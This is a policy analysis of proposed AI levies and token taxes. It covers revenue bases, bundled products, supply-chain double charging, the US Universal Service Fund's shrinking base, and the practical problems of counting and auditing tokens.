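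A chatbot subscription is fairly easy to assign to a country because the provider has the customer's payment details. Sales to businesses are harder. If a London bank buys 10,000 subscriptions for staff in twenty countries, a rule based on billing address would assign all the revenue to Britain, while a rule based on employees' locations would divide it among the twenty. When an app company buys tokens, the host may know where that company is based but not where its customers live. Countries that choose different rules could charge the same sale twice or not at all.

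A group that owes the British tax must register within 90 days of the end of its first accounting period above the thresholds. It pays nine months and one day after the period ends, and files a return within twelve months. One company can file for the whole group. If the invented group first became liable for the calendar year 2027, it would register by 30 March 2028, pay on 1 October and file its return by the end of 2028.

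A foreign seller doesn't need a local office to owe the tax. Tax treaties usually stop a country from taxing a foreign company's business profits unless the company has a fixed place of business there, but governments designed digital services taxes to fall outside those treaties by taxing revenue instead of profits. If the company responsible for a group's British digital services tax doesn't pay, the tax authority can pursue other companies in the group, which helps if one of them has assets in Britain. It is much harder to collect from a small foreign provider with no assets there.

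The EU already has a simpler system for collecting value added tax (VAT), its main sales tax, from foreign companies that sell digital services to consumers. A seller outside the EU can register in one member state and file a single quarterly return showing its sales in each country. That state collects the tax and sends each country its share. A levy for a single EU fund could use a similar return without dividing the money by country. Officials would only need to know that the user was somewhere in the EU.

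### Canada's streaming contribution

Canada has used the same kind of base for a cultural levy. In June 2024 its broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, ordered large streaming services to contribute 5% of their Canadian revenue to funds for local news and for Canadian and Indigenous content. The order covers services that have at least C$25 million of relevant annual revenue in Canada and aren't affiliated with a Canadian broadcaster. A service that just reaches the threshold would owe C$1.25 million a year. The regulator expected to raise about C$200 million a year.

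This "base contribution" is closer to the proposed AI levies than a digital services tax is, because the money goes to named cultural purposes rather than to the general budget. The CRTC also had to separate the covered revenue from a company's other revenue, and it excluded revenue from podcasts, audiobooks, video games and user-generated content.

Amazon, Apple and Spotify were among the companies that challenged the order. In December 2024 the Federal Court of Appeal suspended the disputed payments until it ruled, and it heard the appeals in June 2025. The companies had argued that they might never recover money already paid to the funds, even if they won. Companies that paid an AI levy directly to a cultural fund would face the same risk. A government could hold disputed payments in a separate account, but creators would then have to wait for the courts to rule.

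### Revenue, profit and losses

A revenue levy takes a share of profit equal to its rate divided by the provider's profit margin. If the invented group makes a 10% margin on its $2 billion of local sales, its profit is $200 million. A 3% levy costs $60 million, or 30% of that profit. The table shows the share at other margins, assuming that prices, sales and other costs stay the same.

| Profit margin before the levy | Profit on $2 billion | After a 1.5% levy | After a 3% levy | Share of profit taken by 3% |
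|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $800 million | $770 million | $740 million | 7.5% |
| 10% | $200 million | $170 million | $140 million | 30% |
| 2% | $40 million | $10 million | Loss of $20 million | 150% |
| −10% | Loss of $200 million | Loss of $230 million | Loss of $260 million | No profit to take |

How much the owners keep after corporate income tax depends on whether the group can deduct the levy. With a 10% margin and a 25% tax rate, the group would make $200 million in profit and keep $150 million if there were no levy. If it can deduct the $60 million levy, its taxable profit falls to $140 million and it keeps $105 million. If it can't, it pays tax on the full $200 million and keeps $90 million.

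Supporters of a revenue base can argue that a company making a loss has still used public information and needs supervision. Conway used his comparison with electricity to argue for licensing, but it also applies here, because a power company still bills customers that lose money. Many AI companies make losses because they spend heavily on their next models, so a levy on profit would let them postpone payment for as long as they kept expanding.

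The main objection is that a revenue levy falls hardest on companies with thin margins, such as hosts that compete on price to run other companies' models. It also favours established groups that can fund a loss-making AI service from advertising profits. A new company would have to raise the money from investors.

Income tax systems often let companies set past losses against later profits, but a simple revenue levy doesn't. Suppose a provider sells $2 billion of services in each of two years and, before the levy, loses $200 million in the first year and makes a $200 million profit in the second. It breaks even over the two years but owes $120 million under a 3% levy.

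The British tax offers relief to such companies by letting a group replace the 2% rate with 0.8 times its profit margin on the taxed service. This reduces the bill when the margin is below 2.5%, and a group making a loss pays nothing. With a 3% AI levy, the same formula would help companies with margins below 3.75%. If the invented group's margin were 1%, its profit would be $20 million, and its bill would fall from $60 million to $16 million.

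For AI, this relief would bring back many of the problems that a revenue base avoids. Officials would have to decide how much of a model's worldwide training cost belonged to sales in one country. A large developer could owe nothing in any year when its training costs led to a loss. Exempting an initial amount of revenue, as Britain also does, is a simpler way to protect small companies because officials don't need to examine anyone's costs. Large providers would still pay when they made losses.

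## Deciding which revenue counts as AI revenue

A levy on revenue from AI services works only if officials can separate that revenue from a company's other revenue. Anthropic sells little except AI, but Google and Microsoft also put their models into search engines, office software and advertising systems, often without charging separately for them. Faivre and Cen point out that a narrow base is more precise but needs clear boundaries, while a broad base is easier to administer but may include unrelated activity.

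### Subscriptions and bundles

If a customer pays $20 a month for a chatbot and nothing else, all $20 is AI revenue. Revenue is harder to classify when the subscription includes other products. In 2025 Google sold a $19.99 monthly plan that combined its Gemini chatbot with two terabytes of storage, and sold the same storage alone for $9.99. Under a levy, it could have argued that half the plan's price was for storage.

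Revenue from software suites is harder to divide. Suppose a company sells an office suite for $30 per user a month, with an AI assistant included. A year earlier it sold the suite for $25 and the assistant as a $10 add-on. Supplying the suite now costs the company $12 per user, including $3 for AI, and people use the assistant for 8% of the time they spend in the suite. The table shows how much of the $30 would count as AI revenue under six rules, one of which fixes the AI share of any bundle at 20%.

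| Rule | Calculation | AI revenue per user | 3% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former add-on price | $10 | $10.00 | 30.0 cents |
| Share of the two separate prices | 10/35 of $30 | $8.57 | 25.7 cents |
| Share of cost | 3/12 of $30 | $7.50 | 22.5 cents |
| Fixed percentage | 20% of $30 | $6.00 | 18.0 cents |
| Price rise when the company added AI | $30 − $25 | $5.00 | 15.0 cents |
| Share of usage | 8% of $30 | $2.40 | 7.2 cents |

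The stand-alone price is the best evidence of what customers think the AI is worth, but it goes out of date once the company stops selling the AI separately. In January 2025 Google put its Gemini business add-on, which had cost $20 a month, into its Workspace suite and raised the price of a common plan from $12 to $14. The old add-on price was more than the new price of the whole suite, while the price rise suggested that the AI was worth only $2. Dividing the $14 in proportion to the two old prices gives the AI a share of $8.75. A company could also list the add-on at $1 to reduce its levy, knowing that few people would buy it separately. The law could prevent this by counting only prices at which the company had made substantial sales.

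The result of a cost-based rule depends on whether it includes the cost of training the model. If the company in the example had to add $3 per user for training, AI would account for $6 of a $15 cost, and AI revenue would rise from $7.50 to $12. The company would therefore try to assign training costs to other products. Usage is no easier to measure. Someone might spend two minutes with the assistant on a report that would otherwise have taken two hours, so time can understate the assistant's value. If the law counted actions instead, the company could treat every keystroke and saved file as a use of ordinary software.

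A fixed percentage needs no records of this kind, but it rewards companies for selling bundles that are mostly AI. A company that sells a $20 chatbot and $10 of storage separately has $20 of AI revenue. If it sells them together for $30, and the rule counts 20% of a bundle's price as AI revenue, it has $6. Legislators could require the amount counted to be at least the price the company charges for similar AI sold alone.

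American telephone companies already face such rules under the Universal Service Fund, which charges them a share of certain revenue to subsidise phone and internet access. When a carrier sells phone service in a bundle, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lets it count either the service's separate price, with no discount for the bundle, or the price of the whole bundle. For the office suite, those methods would count $10 or $30 as AI revenue. The fund charges revenue from calls between states, and the FCC lets mobile carriers either treat a fixed 37.1% of their phone revenue as interstate or submit a study of their own traffic. A carrier with a smaller interstate share has a strong incentive to submit a study, so the choice of methods tends to reduce what the fund collects.

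Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that governments should extend VAT to digital services it doesn't yet cover, instead of creating a tax on AI. VAT would apply to the full $30, so governments wouldn't need to work out what share came from AI. But it would also charge people who never use the assistant, and it wouldn't single out AI providers to pay for the public goods they draw on.

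### AI without a price

Many people use AI services that they don't pay for. If a free chatbot shows adverts, the law can count all of its advertising revenue. If a search engine puts an AI summary above its ordinary results, the law needs a rule for deciding how much of the search engine's advertising revenue to count. Suppose the invented group earns $3 billion a year from search advertising in the levying country and shows AI summaries on 40% of searches. If the law counts 40% of that revenue, or $1.2 billion, the group owes $36 million at a 3% levy, on top of the $60 million it owes on its $2 billion of revenue from AI services.

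A share of searches is a poor measure because a search about insurance attracts more advertising than one about medieval history. The law could instead count advertising on pages that contain an AI summary, but the group might then move the adverts to the next page. A free service with no adverts would owe nothing. Where a digital services tax already covers search advertising, the group would pay twice on the same revenue unless the law let it deduct one charge from the other.

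Search engines produce data that developers later use to train models, and Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind a search engine is therefore "AI-related". If such an indirect link were enough, a levy on AI revenue would cover the whole search business.

Companies also use their own models internally, for example to write software, and the law could treat this use as a sale. Suppose the invented group used 40 trillion tokens internally. At the $5 per million it charges customers, those tokens would be worth $200 million, and a 3% levy would be $6 million. Valued at the cost of computing power, $2.50 per million, they would incur a levy of $3 million. The group could lower the first figure by citing the deepest discount it gives any customer, and the second by moving costs to another part of the business. Auditors would have no customer invoices to check against its records.

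Exempting internal use is simpler, but it favours companies that can run AI themselves. A bank that buys $10 million of AI services could bear up to $300,000 of a 3% levy, while a bank running its own model would bear none. A levy could limit the exemption by borrowing a test from the recitals of the EU's AI Act. They exempt a provider's own model from the Act's duties if the provider uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A software company and a tax office might still disagree about whether using AI to write code is "essential" to the company's products.

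Sales between companies in the same group need a different rule. If the levy covers the full price of AI services, officials can ignore internal sales and apply the levy to the first sale to an outsider. That doesn't work for Open Future's 2026 proposal, which covers only model access. A group's model subsidiary could charge its app subsidiary $1 for access that would cost an independent developer $20, cutting a 3% levy from 60 cents to 3 cents. Tax authorities usually judge such prices by what unrelated companies would have paid. Public token prices would help, although large customers negotiate discounts and a group may use a version of its model that nobody else can buy.

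Cloud companies can give away AI with other services. Suppose a customer pays $1 million for storage and computing and receives a $200,000 credit for AI models. The contract lists no AI revenue, but the customer gets services with a list price of $1.2 million for $1 million. If the customer uses the whole credit, AI makes up a sixth of the total list price, so about $167,000 of the payment is for AI, and a 3% levy on that is $5,000. The cloud company could reduce the AI share by raising its list price for storage, which most large customers don't pay anyway. It could also invest in a model developer by supplying computing power and take model access in return. The law would need a way to value that exchange, since the cloud company pays no cash for the access.

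### What company accounts show

Published accounts would give officials little help in identifying AI revenue. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports revenue from search, YouTube advertising, cloud services and a category that combines subscriptions with devices, and each of these includes AI alongside other products. Microsoft told investors in January 2025 that its AI business had passed an annual revenue rate of $13 billion, but its audited accounts don't report AI revenue separately. Accounting standards let a company report its divisions as its managers run them, so it can include AI in a larger division.

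The standards require companies to divide a bundle's price in proportion to its parts' separate prices, but their main purpose is to put revenue in the right period. If a customer pays monthly for a suite and receives the AI and the other software in the same month, dividing the price wouldn't change that month's revenue, so the company usually doesn't need to do it. An AI levy would therefore need its own return and its own rules for auditors.

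Even companies that sell only AI can report different revenue from similar sales. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company's marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer may report $100 or $80, depending on which company controls the service before the customer gets it. A 3% levy on that revenue would be $3 or $2.40.

### Charging the same work more than once

After deciding how much of a price is for AI, lawmakers still have to decide which company in a supply chain should pay. Suppose a model provider sells access to an app developer for $100. The developer uses it in a product and sells that product for $200 to an integrator, a company that installs software for large organisations. The integrator then charges a hospital $300. A 3% levy on every sale collects $3, $6 and $9. The total of $18 is 6% of the final price, because the levy applies to the provider's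 $100 three times and to the developer's added $100 twice.

Those figures assume that nobody raises prices. If each company raised its price enough to keep the same amount after the levy, the hospital would pay $318.94. The 94 cents above $318 is a levy on the levies already included in the price. A single company that did all three jobs and charged $300 would owe only $9, so a levy on every sale gives companies a reason to merge or to do more of the work themselves.

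Legislators could reduce the total in several ways. The table compares them at the original prices.

| Rule | Model provider pays | App developer pays | Integrator pays | Total | Share of final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge every sale | $3 | $6 | $9 | $18 | 6% |
| Charge only the last sale | $0 | $0 | $9 | $9 | 3% |
| Charge every sale and credit earlier levies | $3 | $3 | $3 | $9 | 3% |
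| Charge only the model provider | $3 | $0 | $0 | $3 | 1% |

Charging only the last sale requires each seller to know whether its customer will resell the service. The Universal Service Fund uses this rule, which excluded about $35 billion of sales between carriers in 2024, according to the FCC's *2025 Monitoring Report*. The law also has to define a last sale. The hospital is the final buyer of the software, but it uses the software to treat patients. If only sales to consumers count, as Korinek and Lockwood propose, nobody in this chain pays the levy. Most economists would accept that result because they generally oppose taxing business inputs, but the levy would then miss a large part of the AI market.

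The credit system works like VAT. The app developer owes $6 on its sale, subtracts the $3 that the provider has already paid, and sends the government $3. If the integrator disappears without paying, the government still has $6, whereas under a last-sale rule it would have nothing. But many more companies have to file returns, and exempting small ones can increase the total levy. If the app developer were exempt, it couldn't pass on a credit for the provider's $3, and the integrator would owe the full $9, making $12 in all.

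Charging only model providers involves the fewest companies and is closest to the idea of a levy on general-purpose AI. The rate would have to be 9% to raise $9 from this chain. A provider that also made the app and installed it would owe 9% of $300, or $27, unless officials worked out what it would have charged for the model alone, which brings back the problem of internal prices.

### Who is a provider?

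The EU's AI Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. Both the model provider and the app developer in the example are therefore providers, because the app is an AI system. A levy meant to reach only the model provider would have to apply to providers of general-purpose models.

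Companies that adapt a model make the boundary less clear. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat such a company as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the company would have to use more than 3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning a model to review contracts uses far less, so a company that did this wouldn't become a model provider. Applying the same threshold to a levy would largely answer Faivre and Cen's worry that a levy could discourage small firms from adapting models. A company that crossed the threshold would owe the levy on its own sales, while the original provider might already have paid on the access it sold. Legislators would still need to provide a credit to avoid charging the levy twice.

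The Act doesn't define AI revenue, because its duties don't depend on revenue. For that, the most detailed recent draft is Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would take half the shares of large AI companies. It applies to a company whose gross receipts from AI businesses exceed $200 million in a year. The bill counts businesses "engaged in activities related to" any of these:

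- AI data centres
- chips, computers and networking equipment for AI
- AI services, which it defines as developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations
- advanced robotics

This definition extends well beyond model providers. A chipmaker's sales count if the buyer will use the chips in an AI data centre, which the chipmaker may not know. An app that uses a large model might count as a business "related to" distributing it. But a developer could sell a smaller model, trained below the threshold to imitate a larger one. The Treasury would have to adjust the threshold every year as training methods improve, but lowering it would also catch more small developers.

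The bill addresses several of the avoidance methods described above. It adds together the receipts of companies under common control, so a group can't escape by splitting its AI business into subsidiaries with $150 million each. Business customers whose AI purchases exceed an existing tax threshold of about $32 million a year must also report the names of their AI suppliers and how much they paid them. Those reports would help officials check sales of chips and data centres, but they would reveal little about chatbot subscriptions, which companies sell mostly to people and businesses that spend far less.

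The bill would break up groups that mix AI with other products. After 90 days, an AI company could no longer share directors with a non-AI company or belong to a group that did anything else. A search engine would then have to buy AI from an independent company, at a price officials could see. But the bill has no rule for dividing the price of the $30 office suite before the separation.

The bill doesn't need a precise rule for counting AI receipts because they determine only whether a company owes the tax, which it pays in shares. If officials overestimate a company's AI receipts at $2.2 billion instead of $2 billion, the company is above the $200 million threshold either way. Under a 3% levy on revenue, the same mistake would cost the company $6 million. Legislators who borrowed the bill's definitions for a percentage levy would need much more precise rules for counting AI revenue.

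### The Universal Service Fund's shrinking base

The Universal Service Fund is an example of a levy that depends on a category of revenue that companies are moving away from. Under a 1996 law, American telecommunications carriers contribute a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international phone services. The money subsidises rural networks, low-income households, schools, libraries and rural health care.

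The FCC sets the percentage every quarter by dividing the fund's expected costs by the carriers' expected revenue from these services. Carriers usually add the charge to customers' bills, and the money they collect this way also counts as revenue. USAC's *Contribution Factors* explains that the fund's administrator therefore reduces each carrier's base so that the carrier doesn't pay the charge on that money.

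The rate was below 6% in 2000, according to Broadband Breakfast's *USF Contribution Factor Expected to Hit Record 39.3 Percent*. The table's figures come from the FCC and USAC, and its 2025 payments come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026).

| Year | Revenue subject to the charge | Payments from the fund | Rate in the first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
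| 2016 | $57.5 billion | $8.7 billion | 18.2% |
| 2017 | $53.2 billion | $8.9 billion | 16.7% |
| 2018 | $50.9 billion | $8.5 billion | 19.5% |
| 2019 | $45.3 billion | $8.3 billion | 20.0% |
| 2020 | $41.4 billion | $8.3 billion | 21.2% |
| 2021 | $37.9 billion | $8.6 billion | 31.8% |
| 2022 | $34.9 billion | $7.3 billion | 25.2% |
| 2023 | $33.8 billion | $8.4 billion | 32.6% |
| 2024 | $32.9 billion | $8.6 billion | 34.6% |
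| 2025 | – | $8.5 billion | 36.3% |
| 2026 | – | – | 37.6% |
| 2027 | – | – | 48.3% (proposed) |

The USF contribution factor has risen faster since the summer of 2026. It went from 38.8% in the third quarter to 42% in the fourth, and is set to reach 48.3% in the first quarter of 2027, its third record in a row (Neenan, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027*). A carrier that passes on the full charge will then add $4.83 to every $10 of interstate calls.

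The long-term increase came from a fall in the revenue subject to the charge, not from higher spending. Between 2016 and 2024, that revenue fell by 43%, while the fund's payments fell by about 1%. Over the same period, the companies that report to the FCC increased their revenue from services outside the charge, such as internet access, by 51% to $469 billion. Their mobile phone revenue, as the FCC defines it, fell from $66 billion to $27 billion, even though Americans kept using mobile phones. A mobile plan covers calls and data at one price, so a carrier that assigns more of that price to data pays less into the fund.

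The same thing could happen to an AI levy that covered only products sold as AI. If the invented group moved half of its $2 billion of local AI revenue into office suites and advertising, a 3% levy would raise $30 million instead of $60 million. A government that needed $60 million would have to double the rate, which would give the group more reason to move the rest. AI revenue is growing quickly, unlike phone revenue, so the problem might take years to appear, though companies can repackage software much faster than households gave up landlines.

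The FCC has had trouble widening the base by itself. In 2006 it extended the charge to internet phone services, and a court upheld the decision in 2007. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the ruling would let the FCC include broadband or online platforms today, because the court deferred to the agency under a doctrine the Supreme Court has since abandoned. An AI levy would run into similar trouble if the law creating it named particular products and didn't clearly allow officials to add new ones.

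Members of Congress have introduced bills to make both broadband companies and "edge providers", which supply content and services over the internet, pay into the Universal Service Fund (USF). Telecompetitor cites a consultants' estimate that adding broadband revenue would cut the levy rate from 30% to about 4%, though critics say the change would make broadband more expensive. Keith (2026), in *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook*, reports that policymakers are also considering cloud companies and other heavy users of the networks. If they go ahead, American AI providers could pay a levy that Congress designed for telephone companies. Online companies reply that they already invest in networks and that their revenue may be too unpredictable to support the fund.

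The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, would have taxpayers pay for the fund instead of any class of company, arguing that "all taxpayers" are the broadest possible base (ITIF, 2025). Using the federal budget would end disputes about which revenue counts, but the programmes would then have to compete for money every year.

*Americans could face $100 hike in internet bills* (Miller, 2026) reports that Senators Deb Fischer and Ben Ray Luján are working on a draft bill that would charge households and businesses for each broadband connection. They haven't filed it, and Fischer dismissed the report as gossip. With a charge per connection, carriers and officials at least wouldn't have to divide the price of a phone plan between calls and data.

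## A charge on usage, counted in tokens

A charge on tokens could avoid some of the disputes over bundles. If an office suite includes an AI assistant, the host can record how many tokens the assistant processed, and officials don't have to decide how much of the suite's $30 price was for AI. The host can also count the tokens a free chatbot processes. In an op-ed, Representative Greg Casar argued that such a charge is possible because AI companies already track usage to bill their largest customers.

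"Token tax" can mean either a fixed sum for every million tokens or a percentage added to the customer's token bill. Only the fixed sum avoids the problem of bundled sales, because a percentage needs a separate price for the tokens.

### Two charges with one name

The American investor Mark Cuban proposed a fixed charge per token in May 2026. Digital Today reported that commercial AI providers would pay less than 50 cents per million tokens, with exemptions for open-source models and models that people run on their own devices. According to CryptoNewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*, he expected the charge to make large operators more efficient and raise billions of dollars a year.

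That total is plausible if the charge covers free services. Google has reported processing about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, according to the FinOps Foundation, an industry group that studies spending on cloud services and AI. At 50 cents per million tokens, Google would owe $7.8 billion a year on that volume, although many of its users are outside the United States.

Tom Steyer's charge of a fraction of a cent is much less precise, as is Mallory McMorrow's, which The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) describes as a fraction of a cent per token. Half a cent per token would be $5,000 per million tokens, a thousand times the $5 that the invented group charges. Cuban's maximum is one twenty-thousandth of a cent per token.

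In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggested a percentage instead, "a 10% surcharge on token charges". The government would keep the money in a protected fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and decide later how to spend it. Bill Gates and executives at the investment firm Bridgewater also want a consumption tax on tokens, so that the tax system stops encouraging employers to replace people with machines. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, describes the price of a token as the "wage paid for machine labor".

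Weinberg chose 10% because it roughly matches the payroll tax rate that American employers pay. But the same rate raises less money when the tokens cost less than the worker they replace. If an employer replaces a worker who earns $60,000 with $6,000 of tokens, the government loses $6,000 in payroll tax and gains $600 from the surcharge. To make up the loss, the surcharge would have to be 100%.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% federal tax on revenue from the use of models, with the money "redistributed in some way". Osmonbekov reports that he called it a "reasonable solution to the problem", although it was against his economic interest. The tax would be levied on revenue, so collecting it would not require counting tokens, although Bloomberg Government describes it as a token tax.

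### When the price of a token changes

Cuban's maximum and Weinberg's surcharge would at first raise the same amount from the invented group. The group sells 400 trillion tokens a year at $5 per million, so 50 cents per million comes to $200 million, or 10% of its revenue. The table shows what happens if the price changes and customers adjust their use to keep their total spending the same.

| Price per million tokens | Tokens sold | Revenue | Charge at 50 cents per million | Share of revenue | 10% surcharge |
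|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 200 trillion | $2 billion | $100 million | 5% | $200 million |
| $5 | 400 trillion | $2 billion | $200 million | 10% | $200 million |
| $1 | 2,000 trillion | $2 billion | $1 billion | 50% | $200 million |
| 50 cents | 4,000 trillion | $2 billion | $2 billion | 100% | $200 million |

At $1 per million tokens, the fixed charge would take half the group's local revenue, as would a 5% fee on its worldwide AI revenue.

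Dave Friedman, who writes a Substack newsletter, raised this problem in a reply to Cuban. According to The AI Daily Brief, he said token prices had fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. Another 200-fold fall would cut the group's price from $5 to 2.5 cents per million tokens, making a 50-cent charge 20 times the price. Legislators could cut the charge in step with prices, to a quarter of a cent, but the group would then pay only $1 million if customers bought no more tokens than before. Friedman concludes that a fixed charge must either become confiscatory or raise almost nothing.

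More recent evidence makes such a collapse less certain. The FinOps Foundation agrees that prices for a given level of capability fell about a hundredfold between 2022 and 2024, but customers who moved to better models saved less. The foundation says falling prices are no longer the main trend in 2026, because providers have stopped selling below cost to attract customers. In May, the AI Daily Brief itself described token prices as rising. In July, the technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, called the market transitory, with new data centres and more efficient models still to come.

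Friedman's objection doesn't depend on a forecast, however. A legislature that sets a fixed sum per token has to guess the future price of tokens, and the actual price could be higher or lower. If the price doubles, a charge that began at 10% of the bill falls to 5%. A rule that automatically kept the sum at 10% of the average price would work much like a percentage surcharge, except that buyers of cheap models would still pay the same per token as buyers of expensive ones.

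Prices also differ widely at any one time, even from the same company. The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated that a business processing a billion tokens a day pays Meta $491,573 a year if Meta may not retain its data, and $37,677 if Meta may use the data. Those prices are about $1.35 and 10 cents per million tokens. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would raise the higher price by 37% and make the lower price almost six times as high.

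A 10% surcharge has the opposite weakness, because it would take about 13 cents per million tokens from the customer that keeps its data private and 1 cent from the one that shares it. Yet Meta presumably gets similar value from both, since it gives up 92% of the price in return for the data. To charge the two equally, officials would have to put a value on the data.

### What a million tokens is worth

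According to Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), Friedman also argues that a token is an internal accounting unit, not a measure of value, work or energy. A company can use a million tokens to write spam or to analyse a difficult contract.

On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, open-source models processed the most tokens, but the investment firm Activant Capital found that revenue was concentrating sharply in closed models. A fixed charge per token would therefore fall most heavily on the models that earn least per token. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would double the price of a model that costs 50 cents per million but add only 2% to the price of one that costs $25, which would give customers a reason to choose the more expensive model.

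Many taxes ignore price on purpose. A tax on each litre of spirits is the same for a cheap bottle as for an expensive one of the same size, because the harm depends on how much people drink. That case is hard to make for tokens, because a million tokens of spam may do more harm than a million tokens of legal analysis, and the seller earns no more from them.

A falling token count also doesn't reliably mean less computing power, which weakens Cuban's argument about efficiency. Suppose a large model answers a question in 1,000 tokens, and a small model needs 3,000 but uses a tenth of the computing power per token. The small model uses 30% as much computing power in total, yet its provider would owe three times as much. Evans notes that new models differ greatly in how many tokens they use. Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, has studied whether token use is growing faster than the measurable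 value it produces, a pattern he calls "tokenflation" in the TWIML AI Podcast's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026).

A percentage surcharge largely avoids the objection about value, because customers pay more for tokens that are worth more to them. But the surcharge is calculated from the price, so the number of tokens itself makes no difference to the bill.

### A plan for collecting the charge

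Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describe how a government might collect a token tax. The tax would be a percentage of the price of the tokens, so if the rate is 10% and a customer's tokens cost $1, the government receives 10 cents. They propose charging it at the point of sale, in the country where the customer uses the tokens, and exempting AI companies below a revenue threshold.

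Like Korinek and Lockwood, Irwin and colleagues would charge only final consumers. They also present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favouring AI over human workers. Exempting businesses fits poorly with that aim, because businesses are the employers who choose between AI and workers, and most of the AI they buy would be untaxed. Steyer's campaign instead wanted to tax "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers".

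The exemption would also reduce revenue. If consumers account for $600 million of the invented group's $2 billion, a 10% tax raises $60 million instead of $200 million. Most of those consumers probably pay a monthly subscription rather than paying by the token. As with an ordinary sales tax, the tax on a $20 subscription would be $2 whether the subscriber used a thousand tokens or a billion.

The cloud company that runs a model would record the tokens, calculate and collect the tax, and report it to the government. Large cloud companies already record how much computing power each customer uses and whether it goes to training or inference, so the law would have to require them to add token counts. The cloud companies could then act as an independent check on the model's developer.

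That independence disappears when one company both develops and runs the model, as Google does. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to such a company, which would then check its own count. A cloud company that has invested in a developer might also audit that developer leniently.

Charging where the customer is could partly answer another of Friedman's objections, that a tax on domestic providers subsidises foreign ones because American businesses would send their requests abroad. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, made the same point about Cuban's plan. A charge on every sale to an American customer would treat domestic and foreign suppliers alike, provided that the government could collect from the foreign ones. Wossnig considers the objection decisive for a country that is home to the main providers but weak for one that imports AI, such as Britain.

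### Checking the count

A fixed charge per token needs a reliable count, and the provider controls how its software counts. That software, called a tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. One tokenizer might count "unforgettable" as one token, while another cuts it into three ("un", "forget" and "table").

Friedman objects that providers write their own tokenizers and can therefore shrink the base without changing what they sell. Suppose the invented group introduces a tokenizer that splits the same text into 25% fewer tokens, reducing its total from 400 trillion to 300 trillion. It then raises its price from $5 to $6.67 per million tokens so that customers pay the same. Cuban's charge falls from $200 million to $150 million, while Weinberg's stays at $200 million.

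Irwin and colleagues are less concerned about this, because they expect a token tax to encourage better tokenizers and save energy. Some of the saving would be real, since a model writes its answer one token at a time and fewer tokens mean fewer steps. But the government would lose a quarter of the revenue from the tax even though people used AI as much as before. A provider can't easily change the tokenizer of a finished model, which has been trained to work with one vocabulary, but it can use a different tokenizer in its next model.

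Billing offers some protection against providers deliberately underreporting tokens. If the law required the same number on the invoice and the tax return, a provider that left out a million tokens would save 50 cents in tax but lose $5 in revenue. This protection covers only tokens that appear on an invoice.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often hide those steps. A 500-token answer might follow 5,000 hidden tokens, so a charge that missed the hidden ones would cover only an eleventh of the total. Irwin and colleagues point out that hidden tokens count towards usage without always appearing on the customer's bill, and that an outside auditor can't see them. If a provider bills for hidden tokens, customers have to trust its count. The provider then has a reason to overstate the count to customers and understate it to the tax authority, so it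 is more important to check that the two records match.

Token counts also vary by language. The AI Daily Brief reports that text in Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as in English, and text in some less common languages takes 10 to 15 times as many. A letter that takes 1,000 tokens in English could take 15,000 in one of those languages. A provider that bills by the token already charges 15 times as much for the longer version, and either kind of token tax, a 10% surcharge or a fixed sum per token, would also be 15 times as much.

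A government could avoid some of these problems by publishing an official tokenizer and requiring every provider to use it for tax purposes. That would settle how to count visible text, but not how to count images or the reasoning that only the provider can see. Counting characters would be simpler, though it would favour Chinese, which needs far fewer characters than English to express the same thing.

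Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of checks, each of which the cloud company would try only if the one before it failed:

- **Outside checks.** Auditors compare the developer's reported tokens with independent logs, without seeing inside the model. Researchers might help by building watermarks into a model's output, by estimating hidden reasoning from questions and answers, or by running models on secure hardware that can confirm the count.
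- **Standard rates.** If auditors can't verify the count, they charge the developer for the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses. An independent commission would keep the averages up to date and set separate rates for different languages. The idea comes from oil taxation in Norway.
- **Inside access.** The developer has to show outside auditors how its model generated the tokens. Irwin and colleagues want to keep this as a last resort, because developers regard that information as a trade secret.

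Suppose the standard for a model is 2,000 tokens per request, and its developer reports 1.2 trillion tokens for a billion requests. The standard implies 2 trillion, so at 50 cents per million tokens, the developer would owe $1 million instead of $600,000. But the standard is an average, and a model might use 300 tokens to answer a simple question and several million to write a program. A developer with mostly simple requests would therefore pay too much. A developer with mostly long requests would pay more than the standard amount if it reported honestly, but it could under-report its tokens down to the standard.

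The plan isn't ready to use. Irwin and colleagues write that "black-box token audits and norm taxes are unsolved problems", meaning the outside checks and the standard rates. So for now, only the last-resort stage would work. In the same paper, they rate a token tax "high" for how easily officials could audit it, which is hard to reconcile with that admission.

Officials could do without much of this machinery for a percentage tax, though, because that tax depends on what the customer paid, which invoices and bank records show. Irwin and colleagues sometimes argue as if their tax were a fixed sum per token. They prefer it to a tax on operations partly because the tax on 1,000 tokens would stay the same if a model became twice as efficient. But their tax is a percentage of the price, so it would halve if competition halved the price.

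### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

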